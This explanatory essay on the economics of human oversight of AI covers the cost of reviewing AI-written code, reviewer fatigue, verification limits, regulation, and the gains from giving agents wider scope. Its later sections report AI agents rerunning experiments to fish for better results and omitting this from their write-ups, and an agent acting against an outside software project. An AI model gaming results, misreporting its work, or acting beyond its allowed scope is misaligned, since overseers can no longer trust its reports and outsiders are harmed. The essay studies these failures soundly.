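The term (1 − *r*)/*s* shrinks as the AI gets faster but stays above zero, so *S* is always less than 1/*r*. If *r* is 10 percent, an AI that does its part 20 times faster makes the whole job 6.9 times faster, one that is 100 times faster makes it 9.2 times faster, and no AI could make it more than 10 times faster. Computer engineers call this result Amdahl's law.

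If an engineer used to need two and a half hours to fix a fault and now needs 15 minutes to review an agent's fix, they can handle at most 10 times as many faults as before. Hiring more reviewers would raise the firm's total output but not its output per engineer. Reviewing only one fix in four would raise the limit per engineer to 40 times, but it would let more errors through.

The ceiling also changes *w*. Once reviewers' hours limit how many corrections the firm can sell, an hour of review is worth the profit on the corrections it could have cleared. If each correction earns $60 and an engineer can clear four an hour, *w* is $240, not $100, and the time spent on one review costs $60 instead of $25. (All of this assumes a fixed list of tasks. The gain from jobs that nobody could review at all belongs to the autonomy premium.)

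### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies record every change and who approved it, which makes them the best place to study review. A programmer normally submits a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

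The share of the company's pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many others as before without comment. Because the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its old level, the number with human comments still grew to about 1.7 times its old level, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Keeping the old 39 percent would have required each reviewer to comment on about twice as many pull requests.

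He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality when review became thinner. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to extra bug fixes in the following two weeks. Taken at face value, this means the reviews the company dropped were catching few expensive errors, and dropping them probably saved money. But these measures miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

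Pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to approval than others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, although He and colleagues found no increase at their company. These studies compare AI-written code with human-written code, but measuring the human-oversight cost requires comparing the same AI-written code with and without review.

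*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, conducted in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing, which is 15 to 25 percent of a 40-hour week. If AI did everything else instantly and review still took as long per change, these developers could produce at most 4 to 6.7 times what they produce now. They already struggle at present volumes. About 47 percent said that since AI began writing code, they more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19 percent said this happens less often. Respondents who used AI to help with review had no less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are more likely to use it. Only 9 percent of the people invited responded, and those with complaints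 may have been more likely to do so.

An older experiment by the research group METR timed the work directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on about half of them, chosen at random. Based on screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4 percent waiting for it. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed than when it was not.

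People often cite the 19 percent slowdown as the time lost to supervising AI, but the trial compared work done with and without AI, so the figure combines the effects of review, prompting, waiting and unhelpful suggestions. It is also out of date. METR (2026) judged that AI probably had a better effect on developers' speed by early 2026 than in the original trial. Its newer data are weak evidence of the size of the change because a pay cut had affected who took part.

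How long a review takes depends partly on what comes with the code. In a survey of 239 reviewers from 31 countries, Rahman and colleagues found that most did not reject AI-written changes on principle. They asked whether the change was small enough to follow, whether someone had explained and tested it, and who would be responsible for it afterwards. Where these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them. Newman and colleagues report the same complaint from interviews, and their respondents' top-ranked remedy was for the author to check the code before anyone else sees it. This moves some of the work from the reviewer to the author, so a firm that counts only reviewers' hours will overestimate its savings.

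The competition argument predicts that firms will review less and less. Evidence from public software projects is mixed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34 percent of the projects that accepted code from AI agents in May 2025 accepted all of it without review, but by February 2026 the share was only 13 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public projects in AI research and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. The review rate fell below 30 percent among "fleet operators," the paper's term for contributors who show the strongest signs of automation.

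### When the system is better than the reviewer

Review is worth more when the reviewer catches more errors, but a reviewer can also make results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 percent of the setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as a reviewer does.

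Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI alone was better than the people, adding people lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). When the people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46).

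In one experiment, an AI working alone was 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for people who saw the AI's answer. People reviewing the AI's answers therefore introduced four more errors per 100 cases than they corrected, so the human-oversight cost was positive even without counting their time. In the same experiment, the AI was also 73 percent accurate at identifying birds in photographs, but people alone were 81 percent accurate and people who saw the AI's answer were 90 percent accurate. On that task, human review reduced errors by 17 per 100 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

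The paper's main comparison is between people and AI working together and the better of the two working alone. A manager can use it to decide whether to combine them at all. The human-oversight cost always uses the AI alone as its baseline. Where people are the better judges, as with the birds, that baseline makes review look more valuable than the paper's own measure does.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper on supervising AI, points out that the 2022 and 2023 experiments in the collection showed no overall effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed all 74 papers behind the original study and found tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, but an engineer gets plenty of it when clients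 complain.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the largest follow-up, draws on 420 papers and covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. Both studies also make the baseline slightly too strong, because the better of two averages from small samples is often partly lucky. Neither problem seems big enough to overturn a result found in two almost entirely separate sets of experiments.

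Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a much wider gap between system and person. The company's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

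The study compares physicians and the system working separately, so it doesn't show whether a physician's review would make the system's diagnoses worse. That depends on how often the physician would overrule a right diagnosis (*f*) and how often the physician would correct a wrong one (*c*). On the hard cases, review keeps accuracy at 83 percent or better if 0.17*c* is at least 0.83*f*, so the physician must correct wrong diagnoses at about five times the rate at which they overrule right ones. A physician who overrules 5 percent of right diagnoses must correct about 24 percent of the wrong ones to keep accuracy at 83 percent.

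That may be achievable, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the patient's blood test rules it out. Hospitals also send their hardest cases to specialists, who did not take part in the comparison. But the fake hotel reviews suggest that people who do much worse than the system alone tend to lower its performance when they have the final decision. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. A hospital study is planned.

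### Reviewing wears down the reviewer

The formula treats *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, as fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that the act of reviewing lowers *c*.

A reviewer needs attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and skill in the work itself. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and after enough requests for permission to continue, users start approving without looking. The agent also does the work that would have maintained the reviewer's skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

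Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. Tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so the next system may become better at producing confident summaries that nobody examines. Reviewers would then catch even less.

This position paper relies on other people's experiments, many of which studied people who used AI for their own work and did not review anything. The best direct evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public projects. Between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so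 the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would still inspect it as closely. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents improved during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, so the data don't show which explanation is right. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56 percent of developers found review more mentally draining than before AI wrote code, while 24 percent disagreed, and 53 percent had less patience for review.

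Some of the remedies in the position paper would save reviewers effort. Automated checks can handle whatever needs no judgment, and the agent can ask for approval only where a person's judgment matters. Other remedies would add to the cost of review, such as enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers, making them do some of the work without AI, or planting known errors to see whether anyone notices. If engineers spent one day a week working unaided, and the firm got nothing else from that day, each hour of review would cost a quarter more. Planted errors are probably the best value of these, since they let the firm measure *c*, which few firms know.

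Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that human oversight will become obsolete as systems become better aligned. They argue that nobody has demonstrated the advances this assumes, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They doubt that a perfect agent is possible or even desirable, because different users want conflicting things. Training on people's preferences, the usual method of alignment, also can't remove the need for good reviewers if the preferences come from worn-out ones. They also note that developers increasingly train systems on feedback from other AI systems, which further reduces the influence of human judgment.

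The reply works against the claim that alignment will make review unnecessary everywhere, but it is less convincing against a firm that only wants to know whether review is worth its cost. The software firm in the example was better off without review as long as its agent was wrong less than 6.8 percent of the time. If reviewers get worse at catching errors, that threshold goes up, so the paper's main argument gives a cost-conscious manager another reason to drop them. A legal requirement for oversight isn't evidence that oversight works. The stronger reason to keep reviewers is to catch rare and very expensive errors, though a bored reviewer is most likely to miss those.

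### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around the scarcity of human checking. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge grows, but the cost of verifying the result can't fall far because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. They suggest that chatbots and image generators spread early because users could check the output in seconds.

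Work that is cheap to automate falls into the "Safe Industrial Zone" if it is also affordable to verify, and into the "Runaway Risk Zone" if it is too expensive to verify. As agents take on longer jobs, more work moves from the first zone to the second. A ten-line code correction belongs in the first, while a three-week move to a new payment system probably belongs in the second, partly because some faults would appear only at the end of the tax year.

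In the risky zone, deploying agents without verification becomes "privately rational," because the firm keeps the gains while much of the possible damage falls on others. The gap between $14 and $24 in the worked example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make the firm bear more of the damage. Such rules raise the *L* that the firm pays in the formula, which lowers its private cost of review even though the review itself costs the same.

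The supply of reviewers may also shrink. People learn to judge work well by doing it, often as juniors, and firms are automating junior work first. Senior experts are also recording what they know in a form that trains their replacements.

The paper also treats alignment as something that needs upkeep, as a measuring instrument needs recalibrating. For any fixed amount of human oversight, alignment starts to decay once agents' abilities exceed people's capacity to check them by more than a certain amount. The decay continues unless institutions add oversight or make it more effective. The paper warns that having AI check AI would give false confidence if the systems had the same blind spots.

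An agent's error rate can rise after a firm stops reviewing its work, although this argument does not rest on measurements of such a rise. A model that nobody changes does not drift by itself, but developers retrain it, the firm gives it new tools, and clients bring problems unlike the ones it was trained on. Suppose the software firm stops reviewing when its agent's error rate is 4 percent, and the rate then rises by half a percentage point a month. Within six months it passes 6.8 percent, and review would pay again. But the managers may not know, because the engineers who used to find the errors are no longer looking. A trial that compares reviewed and unreviewed work for a few weeks would miss this rise and make dropping review look cheaper than it is.

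### When everyone has to review

A legal duty of review removes most of the competitive disadvantage of paying for review, provided that every competitor has to check the same decisions equally carefully. The cost remains, so prices may rise and the whole industry may grow more slowly.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act imposes such a duty for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, watch for anomalies and for their own tendency to trust the machine too much, and override or stop the system. The Act originally applied the article from August 2026 to most of these uses, and from August 2027 to AI built into products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed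 postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Until the duty applies in a particular market, a firm there can still save money by skipping review.

Even once in force, Article 14 would even out competition less than it may seem to. It does not cover most ordinary business software, so the firm that corrects sales tax faults would be free to drop its reviewers. The Act excludes military systems, so it does not cover the competition between states that worries many proponents of the argument. It applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but a European exporter could still lose customers in Asia to a rival that reviews nothing. Private rules have the same limits. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 popular public software projects with written policies on AI contributions, of which 74 percent required human involvement. All contributors to such a project face the same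 rule, but the project still competes with others that have none.

The duty is also vague about how thorough review must be. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system but, outside a few cases such as identifying people from their faces, does not require them to examine each decision. In the worked example, careful review took 15 minutes and cost $14 per correction. An engineer who spent three minutes on each correction, caught a tenth of the bad ones and rejected no good ones would cost the firm $5 in time and $8 in waiting but save it $4 in errors, for a net cost of $9. If the law required only "review," a firm that reviewed badly could comply and spend $5 less per correction than one that reviewed carefully. To remove that advantage, a regulator would have to measure how many errors reviewers catch, for instance by planting some.

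## The autonomy premium

Even a firm that reviews every decision has to choose which ones its AI agents may make. The *autonomy premium* is the gain from widening a system's scope of action without changing the amount of review. The term is not yet standard.

For the software firm, the premium is what changes when an agent that used to get hour-long fixes also gets three-week projects. If an engineer approved every fix before, an engineer approves every project now. (If the firm also stopped reviewing the old fixes, the time that saved would count toward the human-oversight cost.) In symbols, the premium is

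*P* = *V*(wide) − *V*(narrow),

where *V* is the net value of everything the firm gets from the system, after paying for computing and for whatever the system breaks. If *P* is positive, a firm that keeps its agents to small fixes gives it up. If *P* is negative, keeping them to small fixes is the more profitable policy, and competition gives the firm no reason to change it.

Scope has several dimensions, and a firm can widen one without the others. Trading programs buy and sell in fractions of a second without anyone approving each trade, but their owners tightly restrict what they may trade and how much. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use an older three-level scale. Systems at the first level achieve objectives that people set, those at the second adapt to changes in their surroundings, and those at the third develop their own objectives. They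 define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight, which means a very wide scope and no review. Firms can earn an autonomy premium well short of full autonomy, and nearly all the evidence for the premium comes from systems pursuing goals that people gave them.

### Tools and agents

The debate about this gain is older than today's AI agents. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a very capable AI could work in "tool mode," as Google Maps does. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some goal, but the tool displays the result while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought developers could nearly always separate calculating from acting, and so have the intelligence without the danger. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined a similar idea, the "oracle," which only answers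 questions. People could easily confine an oracle and check some of its answers, but the answers might still manipulate them, and its owner might misuse it.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, argues that tools would lose to agents anyway. Part of the argument is economic. People want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute. A self-driving car also does the driving, so its advantage over directions is an autonomy premium. Some of Gwern's other examples concern human-oversight costs, because the task is the same with or without the human. These include a human who slows down a trading program and a chess player whose corrections to a program eventually did more harm than good.

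Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to learn from and how to use its computing power. An experimenter who shifts effort toward the quantities that are hardest to measure can do 50 percent better than one who divides it evenly. But most of the choices in this part of the essay happen inside the computation or during training. A model can pick its own training examples without authority to spend money or alter a client's shop, and its developer can then sell it as a tool. So this argument supports certain ways of training AI more than giving it a wide scope of action.

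The essay's shortest argument is what Gwern calls a trivial proof. Suppose that a system chooses from a set *A* of actions, and its owner enlarges the set to *B*, which includes everything in *A*. The best action in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one:

max *v*(*b*) over *B* ≥ max *v*(*a*) over *A*,

where *v* is the value of an action. An agent that gains nothing by acting can go back to answering questions, so the premium is never negative. Gwern attaches conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and enough time ahead of it to repay its experiments.

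A firm would also need its system to value outcomes as the firm does, which a poorly aligned system does not. And it would need other people not to react to the permission itself, but a client might well leave on learning that the firm's agents can spend the client's money, even if they never spend any. The inequality compares the best available choices, which may not be the ones the firm's system makes.

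*Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool may propose its own use as an agent. The tool looks for the best plan that its owner's resources allow, and it is one of those resources. A good planner would propose this only if the autonomy premium were positive, because it would reject the plan if it expected the tool to do the work badly.

Christiano has described what people lose by insisting on understanding an AI's proposals. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it. Christiano says those who refuse are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do." A firm that tells its agents to propose only what its engineers can follow narrows their scope, even without a written rule on money or tools. Its review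 records would not show the loss, because the agents would stop making proposals the engineers can't follow. The size of the loss depends on how many good ideas are both too hard to follow and too hard to test. For example, engineers could simulate an accelerator or build a small part of it, and approve the design based on the results without understanding the reasoning.

### When no approval could arrive

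Sometimes a system can't reach a person before a decision is due. In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by radio while watching a video feed. Jammers, hills and buildings often cut the link near the end of the flight, and the drone then usually misses. Some newer drones can lock onto a target the pilot has picked and fly the final stretch alone. They have only slightly more autonomy, since a person still chooses the target.

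Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 6.7 piloted drones per hit, compared with about 1.3 self-guiding ones. A self-guiding drone could therefore cost five times as much and still provide as many hits per dollar.

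These are wartime estimates, and nobody ran a controlled trial. The best crews may have received the new drones first, and people who build or use them have reasons to report good results. But the reported gain is so large that even half of it would probably be worthwhile.

The premium also depends on the alternative. Both armies fly drones that trail a long optical fiber, which jammers cannot block, and a self-guiding drone has a much smaller advantage over these than over drones that can be jammed. In general, the gain from acting when nobody can answer is never more than the price of the cheapest way to keep a person within reach. The software firm might let an agent restart a client's crashed shop at three in the morning. Even if an hour's outage costs the client $5,000, the firm would gain at most $800 a night from this if it could hire a night engineer for $800 a shift.

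### From steps to whole projects

An agent that handles only small steps needs a person to divide up the project, explain each step and fit the results together. This work is separate from review, because someone would have to do it even if nobody checked anything. An agent that takes on the whole project does most of this work itself.

METR, the research group that timed developers with and without AI, measures the length of project that agents can manage, which it calls their *time horizon*. This is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's mainly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with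 checkable answers. A three-week project takes one person about 120 working hours. If the trend continued, models would complete half of such projects about eight months after November 2026.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's data treat human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shorten the eight months to about three or lengthen them to a year.

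*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures horizons in the hours a person with little prior context, such as a new hire, would need, and that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and security. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a firm can hand over any 27-hour job. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

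AI models look less capable in evidence from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI and Google's published figures on their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from differences in what counts as a task, but it is consistent with a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

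A time horizon is not itself a premium, because it leaves out what the work is worth and what failure costs. For one project, and with the same review either way, the premium is

*P* = *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *K* − *A*,

where *q* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *G* is the value of success to the firm, *L* is the firm's loss from failure, *K* is the expense of running the agent, and *A* is what the firm would earn by having its engineers split the project into steps for the agent. As an invented example, let the move to a new payment system be worth $30,000, running the agent cost $2,000, and the step-by-step method earn $8,000.

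| Firm's loss if the project fails | Success rate needed to break even | Premium at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 33% | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | 50% | $0 |
| $20,000 | 60% | −$5,000 |
| $100,000 | 85% | −$45,000 |

METR's headline figure is based on a 50 percent success rate, which is good enough for a project that a firm can throw away and restart but dangerously low for one that could corrupt a client's accounts. The longest task an agent can usefully take on may therefore be a month of work in one part of the firm and ten minutes in another.

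### Choosing what to do

A system with still wider scope can decide what to work on next, which in research means choosing which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a test that comes close to measuring the value of that choice.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a model on or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each run, a "Researcher" chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a "Coder" writes and runs the programs. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and the Researcher is either a human expert or an AI model, so runs differ mainly in who directs the research. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

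The main measure, the *compute multiplier*, is the computing the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight problems (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Runs led by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and runs led by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in pay.

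The 2.3 multiplier is not quite an autonomy premium, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the Coder it directed. A better comparison comes from one of the paper's checks, in which Opus 4.8 directed a Coder that was also Opus 4.8. The same model had coded for the experts, so the only change was that it now also chose the experiments. Its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it chose about as well as the best expert or slightly worse. When a single Opus 4.8 agent did both jobs, the multiplier was 0.80 and the cost of using the model fell from $190 to $101 a run.

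Wider scope therefore did not improve Opus 4.8's experiments, but it saved thousands of dollars in expert pay. A multiplier of 0.84 means needing 19 percent more computing for the same result, which at the paper's price of $2.50 an hour adds about $19 to a 40-hour run. If the ratio held for a set of experiments costing $1 million, the extra computing would cost about $190,000, far more than the expert. At that scale Opus 4.8's premium would be negative, while a multiplier of 2.3 would save about $565,000. Wider scope can therefore save money in a small laboratory but lose money in a large one.

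The sign of the autonomy premium may be changing quickly. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Newer models reach a given score much sooner than older ones, but their final results are not as far ahead.

Some features of the test favor the models. The experts could not use AI to help them design experiments or interpret results, although a real laboratory that kept a person in charge would surely let that person ask it for advice. Every problem also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop is statistically uncertain, and it probably exaggerates the harm because the experts had the score when they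 set the baseline. However, the experts cost about 30 times as much per run as the models, and a model with an equal budget might do better.

The models also improved mainly by combining known methods. When 540 of their submissions were labeled by originality, none was classed as an invention. This is weak evidence that the models were less original than the experts, since none of the experts' submissions was classed as an invention either.

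TasteVal supplied the problems, and models seem weaker at finding problems worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the estimate for another human researcher was 77 percent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what research communities went on to publish. The agents found the same broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than the field would also score badly.

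That objection applies less to two other results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A firm should therefore expect more from an agent that chooses how to reach a goal than from one that chooses the goal.

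### Running many copies

A firm has to hire and train each new engineer, while another copy of an agent costs only the computing it uses. But copies add little when each needs a person to hand it work. An engineer who spends 15 minutes explaining each one-hour fix can keep four agents busy. If agents take on 24-hour projects that each need an hour's explanation, the same engineer can keep 24 busy. Much of the gain from copying therefore depends on agents being able to take on long projects.

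Copies can also attempt the same task. If each attempt succeeds half the time, and attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. It is doubtful that the attempts are independent, though. The limits on Leike's retries also apply, since extra copies don't help with a task the model can never do, and somebody has to recognize the successful attempt.

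Research is also limited by how many experiments can be run one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this *serial* computing, and they stress that a bigger cluster is no substitute for a longer run. More machines allow more experiments in each round, but only more rounds give a researcher more chances to learn from the last result. A hundred copies that each run one experiment today therefore cannot do what one researcher does with a hundred experiments in sequence.

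The driverless taxi company Waymo shows what copying can achieve when the work divides easily. Its cars run one driving system and give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This compares the system with people, so it does not measure the autonomy premium, but it does suggest that the system drives well enough for the copies to be worth having.

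Copies of an autonomous system share its faults, though, so errors by a few can take many out of service. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. A human driver's mistake at a closure would not have kept other drivers off freeways across the country. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

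The freeway decision is a change of scope in the strict sense, because the same cars do the same work on fewer roads. Freeways shorten trips and bring in riders. They had a positive premium for Waymo only if the added fares outweigh the ban, the pause and any damage to public trust, which can't be determined from the crash statistics.

### When wider scope makes things worse

The clearest failure so far came from giving agents a research goal and letting them pursue it on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth about $7,500 at TasteVal's price, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently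 published and that neither model had seen.

By a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

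Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully, so wide scope increased the amount of review needed. If the amount of review had stayed fixed, as the definition of the premium requires, a company might have believed the write-ups and adopted a slower method for almost no benefit.

Only part of the shortfall comes from scope. An agent will also disappoint its owner, at any scope, if it cannot carry out a method it already has. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper itself in another trial, but none of them matched the paper's score.

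*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* addresses scope more directly. It gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors firmly rejected what the agents wrote. The agents persisted with dead ends, responded unimaginatively when a design fell short, and drifted away from their instructions. These mistakes get worse with time. An engineer who assigns work in steps can notice a dead end at the next step, whereas an agent with six days may spend five of them on it. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) likewise reports that five models all fell short of the target on 25 research challenges where they had to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

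The harm can also reach people who never agreed to take part. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July 2026 test with open internet access in which an AI model acted against a real software project outside the test.

Overstated results and attacks on outsiders are failures of alignment, and they do more damage when an agent has wider scope. A dishonest agent confined to ten-line fixes can hide a bug in a tax calculation, but one with a research budget can mislead a company about what to build next. A firm that accepts an alignment tax for a more honest agent may recover some of it through a larger autonomy premium.

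### Who bears the losses

As with review, competition responds to the firm's gain, which can differ from the gain for everyone concerned. In the payment system project, failure causes a total loss of $20,000, half of it borne by the client. The firm breaks even at a 50 percent success rate, but the firm and the client together need 60 percent. At 55 percent, handing the project to the agent gains the firm $2,000 on average, while the firm and client together lose $2,500. The firm's managers would widen the agent's scope, and a competitor who cared about clients' losses would look inefficient.

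In war the gap can be much greater. An army counts the targets its drones hit. If a drone that has lost its radio link follows and hits the wrong car, the people in the car bear the loss, and the army may count the strike as a success.

The gains can also go to other people. If Waymo's figure is right, much of the benefit of its driving goes to people who would otherwise have been hurt and who may never have paid for a ride. Waymo's premium is then smaller than the benefit to the public, and competition would spread its cars too slowly. California's ban shifted some of the risk onto Waymo. No one was injured at the construction closure, but Waymo lost its driverless freeway business in the state, so its managers now have a financial reason to care about what happens at the next closure.

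## How to measure the three separately

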